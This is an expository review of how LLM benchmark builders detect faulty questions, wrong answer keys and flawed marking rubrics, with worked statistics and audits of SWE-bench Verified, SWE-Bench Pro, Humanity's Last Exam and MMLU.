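The argument for non-negative correlations assumes that one ability explains the scores. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, suggest that this assumption is more reasonable for language models than for people, because all the models learned by predicting internet text. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, provides some support. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. Rotating the answer options exposes such a preference, so benchmark builders should try it before treating an odd pattern as a fault in the questions.

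Sound questions that test different abilities can correlate negatively when models that are better at one ability are worse at another. If models that are good at one ability tend to be good at the others, and no ability lowers performance on any question, correlations remain non-negative. In PetroBench, the Chinese models averaged 3.6 percentage points more than the others on multiple-choice questions but 0.55 points out of ten less on short answers. A sound question about a Chinese industry standard could have a low or negative correlation with the rest if the models that know the standard are weaker elsewhere. Calculating correlations within each subject or question type would reduce this problem but leave fewer questions to compare.

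Stronger models can also do worse than weaker ones on hard questions with correct keys. Land and Bikel's method flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark whose keys they treated as correct. Weaker models seemed to guess on these questions, and some guessed right, while stronger models settled on a plausible wrong option. Model answers alone can't distinguish such a question from one with a wrong key, so an expert has to decide.

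### When a stronger model fails and a weaker one passes

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, avoid having to rank models from different developers. They compare models of different sizes from the same family and count an inversion whenever a larger model fails a question that a smaller one passes. With 11 models in four families, each question provides ten comparisons. The score for a benchmark is

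alignment score = e^(−12 × inversion rate)

A score of 1 means no inversions. The table gives the scores for four of the 15 benchmarks and the inversion rates calculated from the formula.

| Benchmark | Alignment score | Inversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | 0.87 | 1.2% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 0.85 | 1.4% |
| SuperGPQA, graduate subjects | 0.43 | 7.0% |
| SocialIQA, social common sense | 0.23 | 12.2% |

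(MMLU-Pro is missing because its published figures conflict. Its overall score is 0.36, but the scores for the four families range from 0.51 to 0.57, and the overall score should lie between them.)

Many inversions, in which a smaller model passes a question that a larger one fails, could come from luck. If both models guess on a sound question with three options, as in SocialIQA, this happens 22% of the time (1/3 × 2/3). Lucky guesses are very rare on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and small models solve few AIME problems, so there is little opportunity for inversions. A low alignment score may therefore reflect the answer format as much as the quality of the questions. Qian and colleagues report no expert review of the inverted questions.

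They also used inversions, together with how well each question separated the models, to select about 35% of the questions. The ranking on this subset had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking (1 means identical order), compared with 0.91 for a random selection. Repeated samples from the subset also gave more consistent rankings than samples from the full benchmarks (0.69 against 0.59). But removing questions that larger models fail and smaller ones pass necessarily favours larger models. This exaggerates the differences between models, just as selecting questions that models fail exaggerates difficulty. The average score of Qwen3-32B rose from 69.1% to 92.3%, while that of the smallest DeepSeek model fell from 28.5% to 15.2%.

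Inversions are useful for review because finding them takes only a few models. A builder could run a large and a small model from each of four families and send experts the questions with an inversion in at least three families. If a sound question had a 10% chance of an inversion in each family and the families were independent, only about 0.4% of sound questions would reach the experts this way. The real share would be higher because models from different families make some of the same mistakes.

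## How open-ended and fixed-answer questions are screened differently

A program can compare many models' answers to a fixed-answer question with the key, and a pattern of failures may point to a wrong key. Open-ended questions are harder to screen this way because two different answers can both be good. For example, a well might lose drilling fluid into the surrounding rock through natural fractures, or because the drilling mud was so heavy that it cracked the rock. If a question asks why the fluid was lost and the reference answer mentions only natural fractures, a model that gives the other reason may lose marks.

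A sound question can also have a faulty marking criterion. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts 79 conversations for Japan from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. One criterion, for a conversation about chest pain, gave 9 points for advising the user to call an ambulance on a Brazilian emergency number. None of 54 model answers met this criterion when the team only translated it into Japanese, but 48 met it once it named Japan's number, 119. A criterion that no answer meets is therefore worth checking, as is an answer key that no model matches.

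### What PetroBench's split leaves unchecked

Half of PetroBench's 1,200 questions are open-ended (300 short-answer questions and 300 definitions). During screening, models attempt the fixed-answer questions, which can reveal errors in the answer key. Specialists see an open-ended question only if it is flagged as redundant. No step after the quality score checks the reference answers to the other open-ended questions.

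Wang and colleagues did check the reference answers earlier, during cleaning, using a program and several rounds of proofreading to confirm that each answer belonged to its question. They also filled in incomplete answers. These checks can catch an answer pasted beside the wrong question, but they are less likely to catch a plausible mistake, such as a claim that heavier mud makes fluid loss less likely, unless the proofreader knows the subject well.

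A question's similarity to others is a poor guide to whether an expert should check its answer. A question that resembles no other is, if anything, harder to check, because there is nothing similar to compare it with. All eight models later answered the 600 open-ended questions, so the builders could also have had a judge list those on which most models contradicted the reference answer, and sent them to the specialists.

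### Reference answers that scored below the models

Wang and colleagues had two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, score nine answers to each open-ended question: the reference answer and one answer from each of eight models. Each judge scored every answer out of 10. The team averaged the two scores and called in an expert if they differed by more than 1 point.

| | Short answers | Definitions |
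|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 6.47 | 6.78 |
| Lowest-scoring model | 7.10 | 6.74 |
| Average of the eight models | 7.76 | 7.63 |
| Highest-scoring model | 8.18 | 8.34 |

Every model scored higher than the reference answers on short-answer questions, but Doubao-Seed (6.75) and GPT-5.4 (6.74) scored slightly lower on definitions. The paper states, incorrectly, that every model beat the reference answers on open-ended questions.

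Wang and colleagues explain that the judges also assessed the models' visible reasoning, whereas the reference answers contained only conclusions. The models therefore gained marks for logical structure and depth of explanation.

The published weights allow a rough test of this explanation. Logic counts for 15% of the short-answer mark, and the reference answers scored 1.29 points less than the average model. For logic alone to explain that gap, they would have had to score 8.6 points lower on it, out of 10 (1.29 / 0.15). Visible reasoning must therefore have raised other marks too, such as accuracy, or something else favoured the models. The explanation fits definitions better, because logic and professional depth together count for 20% there, and a difference of 4.3 points on each would be enough. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that LLM judges may also prefer long and fluent answers.

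The averages don't show how many reference answers are wrong. An average of 6.47 could mean that nearly all of them are correct but brief. It could also mean that a third violate a physical law, which caps the mark at 2, and that the rest score 8.7. Publishing the marks for each question would distinguish these cases. Specialists could check the judges' marks by marking the reference answers and the models' answers together, without knowing which were which. Marking the models' answers again with the reasoning hidden would test the builders' explanation.

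The scores show that the judges and the people who wrote the reference answers disagreed about what deserves full marks. Scores on fixed-answer questions can't show such a disagreement, because the key gets 300 out of 300 by definition. A wrong reference answer may also do less harm than a wrong key, since the judges appear to have marked it like any other answer instead of using it as the standard.

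### One answer, a range or several

SimpleQA's questions fall between the two types because they are open-ended in form but should each have one short answer. Haas and colleagues looked for conflicts between each question's original web pages and the answers of several models with web search. They corrected answer keys where they could and removed non-numerical questions that were clearly ambiguous or had sources pointing to different answers, which reduced the set from 1,218 questions to 1,117.

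They removed a numerical question only if the answers in its sources differed from the key by more than 5%, which eliminated another 44 questions. They then replaced the exact keys of the remaining numerical questions with acceptable ranges. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4.

An acceptable range can be much narrower than 5%. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the answer key gives 33.7738 degrees, and any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 is accepted. A 5% margin would have accepted places up to about 180 km east or west. Percentage margins suit quantities such as weights and distances, but a builder needs to set the range for a longitude or a year separately.

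Questions about patients' medical records often have several good answers that a numerical range can't cover. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, describe BRIE, a set of questions that a language model wrote from hospital notes. The builders assigned two physicians to each of 750 questions and dropped 75 because the reviews were incomplete. Of the remaining 675, they kept the 508 that were clinically relevant and had an answer that at least one reviewer judged to have no missing, irrelevant or invented information. They did not remove questions for having more than one good answer.

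Cahoon and colleagues also tested how many BRIE questions could be read in more than one way. They had a model write narrower versions of 100 questions, each version with its own answer. Four physicians then decided which versions were reasonable readings of the original, and they accepted at least one for 87 of the 100 questions. For example, a question about a patient's treatment for high blood pressure could mean the current drugs or all treatment since the diagnosis.

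A rule against multiple readings would therefore have removed most of the benchmark. More precise questions would have been less realistic. The model's first drafts were already more detailed than the questions clinicians usually ask, and the builders had deliberately used more natural wording. The alternative is to accept several answers. When Cahoon and colleagues scored each response against the valid answer it matched best, fact recall (the share of the reference answer's facts that the response contains) rose by 0.12 on average. Some of this rise is automatic, since the best of several scores can't be lower than the original one. The middle of the ranking also changed, with one combination of model and search method moving from tenth to fourth.

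### Testing the marking guide

Builders can reduce marking faults by having several experts write the marking guide. For *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, experts first agreed on common standards. Three experts then worked on each question in separate rounds, at a cost of about $44 to $74 per expert per question. At those rates, using this process for PetroBench's 600 open-ended questions would cost roughly $79,000 to $132,000.

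Even a scoring guide that experts have approved may rank answers badly. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a test for this. Two clinicians independently compare several AI-written notes on the same consultation, and each picks the best and the worst and writes a guide. An LLM judge then uses each guide to score both notes several times. The guide passes only if the worst note's highest score is below the best note's lowest. For example, it fails if the best note scores between 70 and 80 and the worst between 40 and 72. The test catches guides that reward the wrong things and guides that the judge applies inconsistently, but it doesn't measure how well a guide separates average answers.

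Builders can also look for places where LLM judges and experts disagree. For *PatientAgentBench* (2026), clinicians scored 75 conversations between patients and AI systems. The builders used systematic differences between the clinicians' and LLM judges' scores to find and rewrite unclear rules. They counted scores within one point of each other on a five-point scale as agreement, which is lenient because two people choosing scores at random would agree 52% of the time.

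Rewriting a guide without expert marks is riskier. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that such rewriting made LLM judges agree more with each other but no more with people. A builder who checks only agreement between judges could mistake this for an improvement.

### How far experts agree

Suppose two physicians each judge whether 100 answers meet a criterion. Both say yes 43 times and both say no 33 times, so they agree 76% of the time. If each says yes 55 times, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 50.5%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.76 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.52. In JHealthBench-L, physicians agreed on 75.6% of their marks, with a kappa of 0.51.

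The same project reports higher agreement, 93.7%, when physicians reviewed the marking criteria themselves, but this figure is much less informative. Both reviewers approved 955 of the 1,020 criteria, and at least one flagged the other 65. Agreement of 93.7% corresponds to 956 criteria, so the reviewers gave the same verdict on only one of those 65. They would have agreed just as often if each had flagged about 33 criteria at random, so kappa is about 0. A third reviewer might well have flagged a different set.

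Over a third of the issues that Hisada and colleagues corrected came from HealthBench's original scoring guides, not from translation or regional differences. One criterion deducted 8 points for good first-aid advice. In another guide, an answer could both gain 7 points and lose 10 for the same recommendation to stop a drug.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure for 1,100 law and finance tasks. An independent expert reviewed the criteria, and agreement on their validity was 93.9%. This is an approval rate, so it doesn't show whether a second reviewer would have objected to the same criteria. When pairs of experts marked answers to 101 of the tasks, their agreement had a kappa of 0.589.

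Physicians made 60,896 judgements of this kind for HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) and *FrontierFinance* (2026) report different statistics. For *AIReg-Bench*, three legal experts assessed whether each technical document complied with the EU's AI Act. For *FrontierFinance*, graders and a lead expert scored models' work on financial tasks.

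| Benchmark | What experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Kappa about 0.37, calculated from the 22.5% of split cases |
| JHealthBench-L | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Kappa 0.51 |
| PRBench | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Kappa 0.59 |
| AIReg-Bench | Whether a document complies with the law | Krippendorff's alpha 0.65 |
| FrontierFinance | Scores for financial work | Correlation 0.97 |

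Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. A correlation is not comparable to either, because two graders' scores can correlate perfectly even if one grader always gives ten points less. The subject matter may also help agreement in finance, where the graders rarely disagreed about whether a number was correct and differed mainly over whether a financial model was easy to verify and maintain.

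LLM judges often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In PRBench, the average kappa between o4-mini and the experts was 0.603. Agreement also depends on which experts the builder asks. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, the same judge's agreement was 0.779 with one group of physicians and 0.738 with another, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

### Repeated grading and partial credit

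Grading the same answer several times shows whether the grade is stable. Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's LLM judge grade each answer ten times, at a setting that makes its output more random, then read the answers whose grades varied most. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour, and the reference answer is 200. A model replied that she classified three per minute, or 180 per hour, and the judge was inconsistent about whether this was close enough. Other unstable grades came from correct answers with extra information and from replies that hedged or claimed the information didn't exist. Haas and colleagues then rewrote the judge's instructions to specify, for instance, the range to accept for a numerical answer.

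Marks can change even without extra randomness. When Hisada and colleagues had a judge mark the same answers twice with the same criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed. With about 13 criteria per conversation, that is roughly one change per answer. But repeated grading cannot detect consistent errors, such as those of the judge that rejected every Japanese answer because it was looking for a Brazilian emergency number.

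The statistics for finding faulty fixed-answer questions also have versions for partial credit. In the graded response model, which *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses to study judges, each mark above zero has its own threshold. Applied to models answering a question, it is:

P(mark of k or more) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ)))

Here θ is the language model's ability, bₖ is the ability at which a language model has an even chance of getting at least k marks, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If the only marks are 0 and 1 and a is 1, this becomes the Rasch model.

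A builder can then compare models by their expected mark, which *Microstate Response Model* (2026) defines as the sum of each possible mark times its probability. Suppose a strong model has a 10% chance of 0 marks, a 30% chance of 1 and a 60% chance of 2. Its expected mark is 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5. A weak model with chances of 60%, 30% and 10% has an expected mark of 0.5. If the strong models had the lower expected mark, the marking guide might be missing a good answer that only they give.

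Another option is to treat each criterion as a yes/no question with its own difficulty, as *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) does. This can locate the faulty part of a scoring guide, but the model assumes that verdicts on the same answer are independent once the answer's quality is known. A single misunderstanding by the judge could break that assumption by affecting several criteria at once.

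These methods have had little testing as screens for open-ended questions. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) explains that a mark with three levels can carry up to twice as much information as a right/wrong mark, but did not test this because the benchmarks it used had no graded marks. A judge's preferences could also hide faulty questions. If the judge favours long answers, models that write them will do well on every question, so a question with a bad marking guide will look consistent with the rest.

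### When experts disagree

A builder may see disagreement between experts as a sign of a bad question. The HealthBench data give this view some support. Physicians had separately labelled the conversations by type of uncertainty, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often the markers split:

| Type of uncertainty | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| Missing information or unclear wording | 28.0% |
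| Medicine itself uncertain | 13.4% |
| Neither | 13.2% |

Benchmark builders can fix missing information and unclear wording. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should state the uncertainty even when they disagree about how to treat the patient.

The opposing view is that disagreement is information about the subject, and that forcing a single answer destroys that information. Borgohain and Mariathas cite Basile and colleagues, who argue that evaluations should model disagreement instead of imposing a consensus. Otherwise, a model could lose marks for giving an answer held by a respectable minority. BRIE provides some support for this view. Its reviewers disagreed on 116 of the 675 questions about whether the answer was complete. Cahoon and colleagues read 50 of the disputed answers and found that most of the disagreement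 came from preferences about the level of detail and was unlikely to affect a patient's care.

Neither view explains most of the HealthBench disagreement. The uncertainty labels account for only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Physicians' general strictness also matters little, since differences between individuals account for 2.4% of the variation in marks. Much of the rest could come from individual physicians being inconsistent in their own judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined borderline breast biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

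More markers per case would help to separate these causes, but 94% of the HealthBench cases had exactly two. With two markers, a split rate of 22.5% could arise if every physician made a random slip in 13% of otherwise clear cases (2 × 0.13 × 0.87 ≈ 0.225). It could equally arise if the profession were evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest, because two random physicians would differ on half of the divided cases. With ten markers per case, splits of 6 to 4 or closer would occur in about 3% of cases under the first explanation and 30% under the second.

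An even split could still come from an unclear question, so the builder would need two more tests. One is to have the same experts mark the same answers again some weeks later without seeing their first marks. If their marks change at random, the experts are inconsistent. The other is to add the missing detail or clarify the wording and ask again. If the split disappears, the question was unclear. If the same experts keep their positions and give reasons their colleagues accept as defensible, the disagreement is real.

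A faulty question needs to be repaired or removed, while a question on which specialists really disagree needs more than one accepted answer. Unresolved questions can go into a separate uncertain set, as in HLE-Verified. The student-built benchmark dropped every question on which reviewers still disagreed. This avoided having to decide which questions were faulty, but it may have removed those on which good specialists differ.

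## Audits of benchmarks that experts had already reviewed

Experts can disagree about whether a question is faulty, and they can miss faults that they would all recognise, so their approval doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is sound. Several teams have audited benchmarks that experts had approved before release and counted the remaining faults.

### What three reviewers per task missed

The 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from GitHub. Each task pairs a reported problem in a Python project with the code change that fixed it. The model sees the report and the unfixed code and has to write a fix. The fix passes only if it works in hidden tests and doesn't break anything that worked before. These tests serve as the answer key, so a test that rejects correct code has the same effect as a wrong answer in the key.

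To build SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team then checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) faulty. The table gives the kinds of fault, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

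| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the code that the task doesn't specify | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the task doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a good fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three problems that the original programmer fixed at once, but the description covers only one of them. Both tasks passed a review by three engineers, although anyone who compared the tests closely with the description could have found both faults.

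### Why 59.4% is not the benchmark's error rate

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model kept failing them, and faults are more common among questions that models fail. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the engineers didn't re-examine the other 362. If 5% of those are also faulty, the total is about 100 tasks, or 20%.

Some of the 362 tasks are probably faulty. A test that is too lenient lets wrong code pass, so a search among failed tasks tends to miss it. The search also misses faulty tasks that models solve from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes.

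A model that solved every task except the 82 would score 83.6%. The best score had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit. Further gains could therefore come as easily from memorized solutions as from better programming, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

### Agents and engineers on the same tasks

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It has longer tasks, and the best pass rate on its 731 public ones rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026 the company audited these tasks too, and in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it withdrew the recommendation. The audit is the closest thing available to a direct comparison of automated and expert screening, because AI agents and engineers reviewed the same tasks:

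1. An automatic filter read each task's instructions and tests along with several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could read the project's code and run the tests, which helped them tell whether a missing detail was obvious from the surrounding code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision.
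3. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the automatic analysis.

| Who decided | Tasks called broken | Share of the 286 flagged | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and one researcher | 200 | 70% | 27.4% |
| Panels of five engineers | 249 | 87% | 34.1% |

The filter's precision was thus 70% or 87%, depending on whose judgement is the standard. The engineers were also more likely than the agents were to find several faults in one task. Their judgements overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. The largest difference was in lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The agents may have noticed fewer lenient tests because these tests don't produce failed attempts that can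 be investigated.

OpenAI concludes that the agents were conservative. The engineers may also have been too ready to find fault, since they reviewed only tasks that a filter had already flagged. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have tested this.

It would also have shown what the filter missed. Neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the filter's recall is unknown. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. That figure lies between the two counts in the table, so it in effect counts all 445 as sound. If 10% of them are broken, the engineers' total rises from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark, and the filter's recall is 85%. If 30% of them are broken, the total rises to more than half the benchmark and the recall is 65%.

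### An exam whose reviewers didn't have to check the answers

Both programming benchmarks took their material from existing projects. For Humanity's Last Exam, nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote new questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors, describes how the builders chose among them.

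Each question was first tested on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field then reviewed each question one to three times and helped its author improve it. In a final round, organisers and reviewers chose which questions to accept.

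| Stage | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to defeat the models | 70,000 |
| Questions that passed and went to reviewers | 13,000 |
| Candidates after review and revision | 6,000 |
| Questions in the public set | 2,500 |

(The builders kept further questions private, to detect models that had been trained on the public ones.)

The expert reviewers' task was to judge whether a question fitted the guidelines, and they didn't have to verify the author's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. This was risky because a question with a wrong answer key is more likely to pass the screening against models, and the reviewers might not notice the error afterwards.

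The organisers also offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. The builders say that these incentives attracted qualified experts. The same incentives rewarded contributors for questions that models failed, whatever the reason for the failure.

The builders could have saved the thorough check for the 2,500 questions they meant to publish. At half an hour each, this would have taken 1,250 hours, only slightly longer than the 1,080 or so hours needed for a single five-minute review of all 13,000 questions the reviewers received. A thorough check of all 13,000 would have taken 6,500 hours.

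### How many of its answers are wrong

The builders carried out two audits before release, each on a sample of 200 questions. Students from leading American universities had to solve the questions in full, and organisers, authors and auditors discussed each reported error until they agreed. After the first audit, the builders searched the rest of the set for similar problems, such as answers that depended on rounding. After the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. A sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. The builders also paid for reports of errors after release.

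In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published a much higher estimate for biology and chemistry. A forum post with the same title as its report, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), quotes the main findings. Experts in the two subjects, helped by FutureHouse's research tools, compared each answer and its explanation with published work. They found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers to text-only questions. FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to defeat models, which it thought had encouraged trick questions.

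One example asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson, but only five atoms of it have ever existed, it is predicted to be a solid, and papers on the Earth's noble gases don't count it. Another question asks how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampule after opening it. The key gives one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the relevant standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring immediate use of ampules.

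The benchmark's builders, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, responded by reviewing a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to the lower end of FutureHouse's range, when they counted a question as disputed if even one expert objected. They argue that a single reviewer may not know the decades-old paper that supports an answer, and that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience.

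They also point out that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. This could justify another of FutureHouse's examples, which asks what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating. FutureHouse found no good evidence for the keyed answer, nectar, but it could still be the best choice because several of the other options are species found only in New Zealand, where there are no snakeflies. This argument doesn't apply to the ampule question, which has no options to compare.

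The counting rule can greatly change the result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are faulty, and each reviewer independently objects to 60% of the faulty questions and 5% of the sound ones.

| Rule | Faulty questions disputed | Sound questions disputed | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer objects | 60 | 45 | 10.5% |
| Any of three reviewers objects | 94 | 128 | 22.2% |
| At least two of three object | 65 | 7 | 7.1% |

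The true rate is 10% in every row. An auditor who wants a list of questions to investigate should use the second rule, since it catches most of the faults. Experts should settle the disputed cases before anyone quotes an error rate.

### Repairing the whole exam

In February 2026, researchers at Alibaba published *HLE-Verified*, an audit of all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times as a further check on the answer key. Alibaba's own experts then accepted 668 questions unchanged. For faulty questions that looked repairable, two outside teams independently proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because experts disagreed or the team lacked a source or specialist needed to settle the matter.

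The 73% of the exam includes questions with no known fault that would affect scoring. Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the author's explanation, which is not used in scoring. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and put doubtful questions from other fields in the uncertain set. Among the questions not accepted at once, 67% to 77% of the problem statements in engineering, the humanities and similar fields were labelled uncertain, and hardly any were labelled wrong.

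The published scores give a better estimate of how many questions had faults that matter. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 percentage points on the full text-only exam and 38.04 points on the subset whose question or answer had changed. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, that subset must be 9.95 / 38.04 = 26% of the exam. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So about a quarter of these questions had a fault in the wording or answer key that the experts could correct, and some of the uncertain ones may be faulty as well.

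The repairs raised every model's score but didn't change the order of the seven models in the published table, except that two tied models separated. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, rising from 40.4% to 48.2%. Some of the gain may come from the method, because the experts saw the models' answers while deciding the answer key and may have been biased towards them.

A repaired key can also be open to argument. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes the next words and a target model accepts or rejects them. One question is what fraction of the proposed words the target accepts if the same model plays both parts. The original key was "less than 1", because the hardware performs the two calculations slightly differently. The repaired key is exactly 1, which is right in theory, though an engineer who has measured the rate might prefer the original.

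### A random sample of MMLU

For an earlier audit, MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, which avoided the problem of judging a benchmark by its failed questions. Fourteen experts checked the wording and options of all 5,700 questions, then worked out each answer and compared it with the key, tracing the question to its original source where they could.

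More than 9% of the sampled questions were faulty, but the estimate for all of MMLU is 6.49%. The sample has 100 questions from each subject, whereas the estimate weights subjects by their size in MMLU. This weighting lowered the rate, so smaller subjects must tend to have a higher share of faulty questions. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on the full virology sample, but first once the faulty questions were removed.

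Newer models have made it easier to find wrong keys in MMLU. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 (91%) had a wrong key. These 63 are 1.2% of the questions tested, far below the rate that Gema and colleagues estimated. But their estimate, from MMLU-Redux, also covers questions with unclear wording or several right answers, on which models may agree with the key by luck.

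### Reviewers, time and pay

The table compares the reviews by the number of people who looked at each question. Where a project reports a range, the total shown is the low end of that range.

| Review | Reviewers per question | Reviews in total | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, before release | 3 | 5,097 | None |
| SWE-bench Verified, audit | At least 6 | 828 | None |
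| SWE-Bench Pro, audit | 5 | 1,430 | 74% overlap with agents on kinds of fault |
| Humanity's Last Exam, before release | 1 to 3 in the first round | 13,000 | None |
| MMLU-Redux | 1, with 3 in some subjects | 5,700 | Kappa of 0.64 to 1.0 in five subjects |

The number of reviews is a poor guide to their quality. Humanity's Last Exam had the most reviews, but its reviewers did not have to check the answers. SWE-bench Verified used about ten reviews for every task it kept, but at least a sixth of those tasks were faulty. Reviewers need instructions to look for the likely faults. For a programming task, that might mean listing everything the tests require and checking that the description includes each item.

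None of these projects published what it paid its reviewers, but *LexRubric* offers a rough basis for an estimate. The legal experts who wrote its marking guides cost $44 to $74 each per question. At those rates, the engineers' reviews of SWE-Bench Pro would have cost about $63,000 to $106,000, and reviewing all 731 tasks the same way would have cost $161,000 to $270,000.

### Which questions experts should read

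The argument for having experts read every question is that they can find faults no automatic check would catch, such as a wrong answer key that the models have also learned. This is feasible for a small benchmark. Two experts who each spend half an hour per question need 300 hours in total to review 300 questions. The builder of a large benchmark may have to choose between a quick look at every question and a proper check of some, and Humanity's Last Exam shows that a quick look can miss faults.

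Reading only flagged questions makes better use of expert time when the automatic check is good. On SWE-Bench Pro, it saved 2,225 reviews, and the engineers found something wrong in most of the tasks they read. But faults that the check misses go into the benchmark. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested signals based on the probabilities that models assign to the answer options. Of 373 MMLU questions that also appear in MMLU-Redux, experts had labelled nine as faulty, and the signals caught between two and four of them. A builder who read only the flagged questions would have missed the other five to seven, though recall measured on nine faults is very uncertain.

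A compromise is to have experts read the flagged questions and a random sample of those that passed. Reading the sample won't remove many faults, but it shows roughly how many remain, and the builder can then decide whether to read more. Mixing the two groups without labels also makes the review fairer, because reviewers can't assume that every question is suspect.

*From Small to Large* audited medical questions in this way, but with a model as the auditor. It mixed the 552 questions that models had failed or disagreed about with 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve models had answered correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 chose its own answer to each question before judging the answer key, and it couldn't see which group the question came from. In total, 125 of its objections stood, all of them to questions among the 552, which is good evidence that this group was the right place to look.

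However, a clean sample of 60 doesn't prove the other questions are sound. If 5% of a group is faulty, a random sample of 60 will contain no faulty questions about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so the true rate could be nearly 5%. Five percent of the 2,524 questions outside the suspicious group would be about 126, as many as the audit found.

### Estimating the faults that remain

Suppose a benchmark builder has 1,200 candidate questions, as many as the finished PetroBench contains. Automatic checks flag 200 and pass 1,000. Specialists then read the 200 flagged questions mixed with a random 100 of those that passed. They find and remove 120 faulty questions among the flagged ones, and find 4 faulty questions among the 100 that passed.

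1. The estimated share of faulty questions among those that passed is 4 / 100 = 4%.
2. Of the 1,000 that passed, about 40 are therefore faulty. The specialists have removed 4 of these, so about 36 remain among the 900 that nobody has read.
3. The benchmark now has 1,200 − 120 − 4 = 1,076 questions, and 36 / 1,076 = 3.3% of them are faulty.
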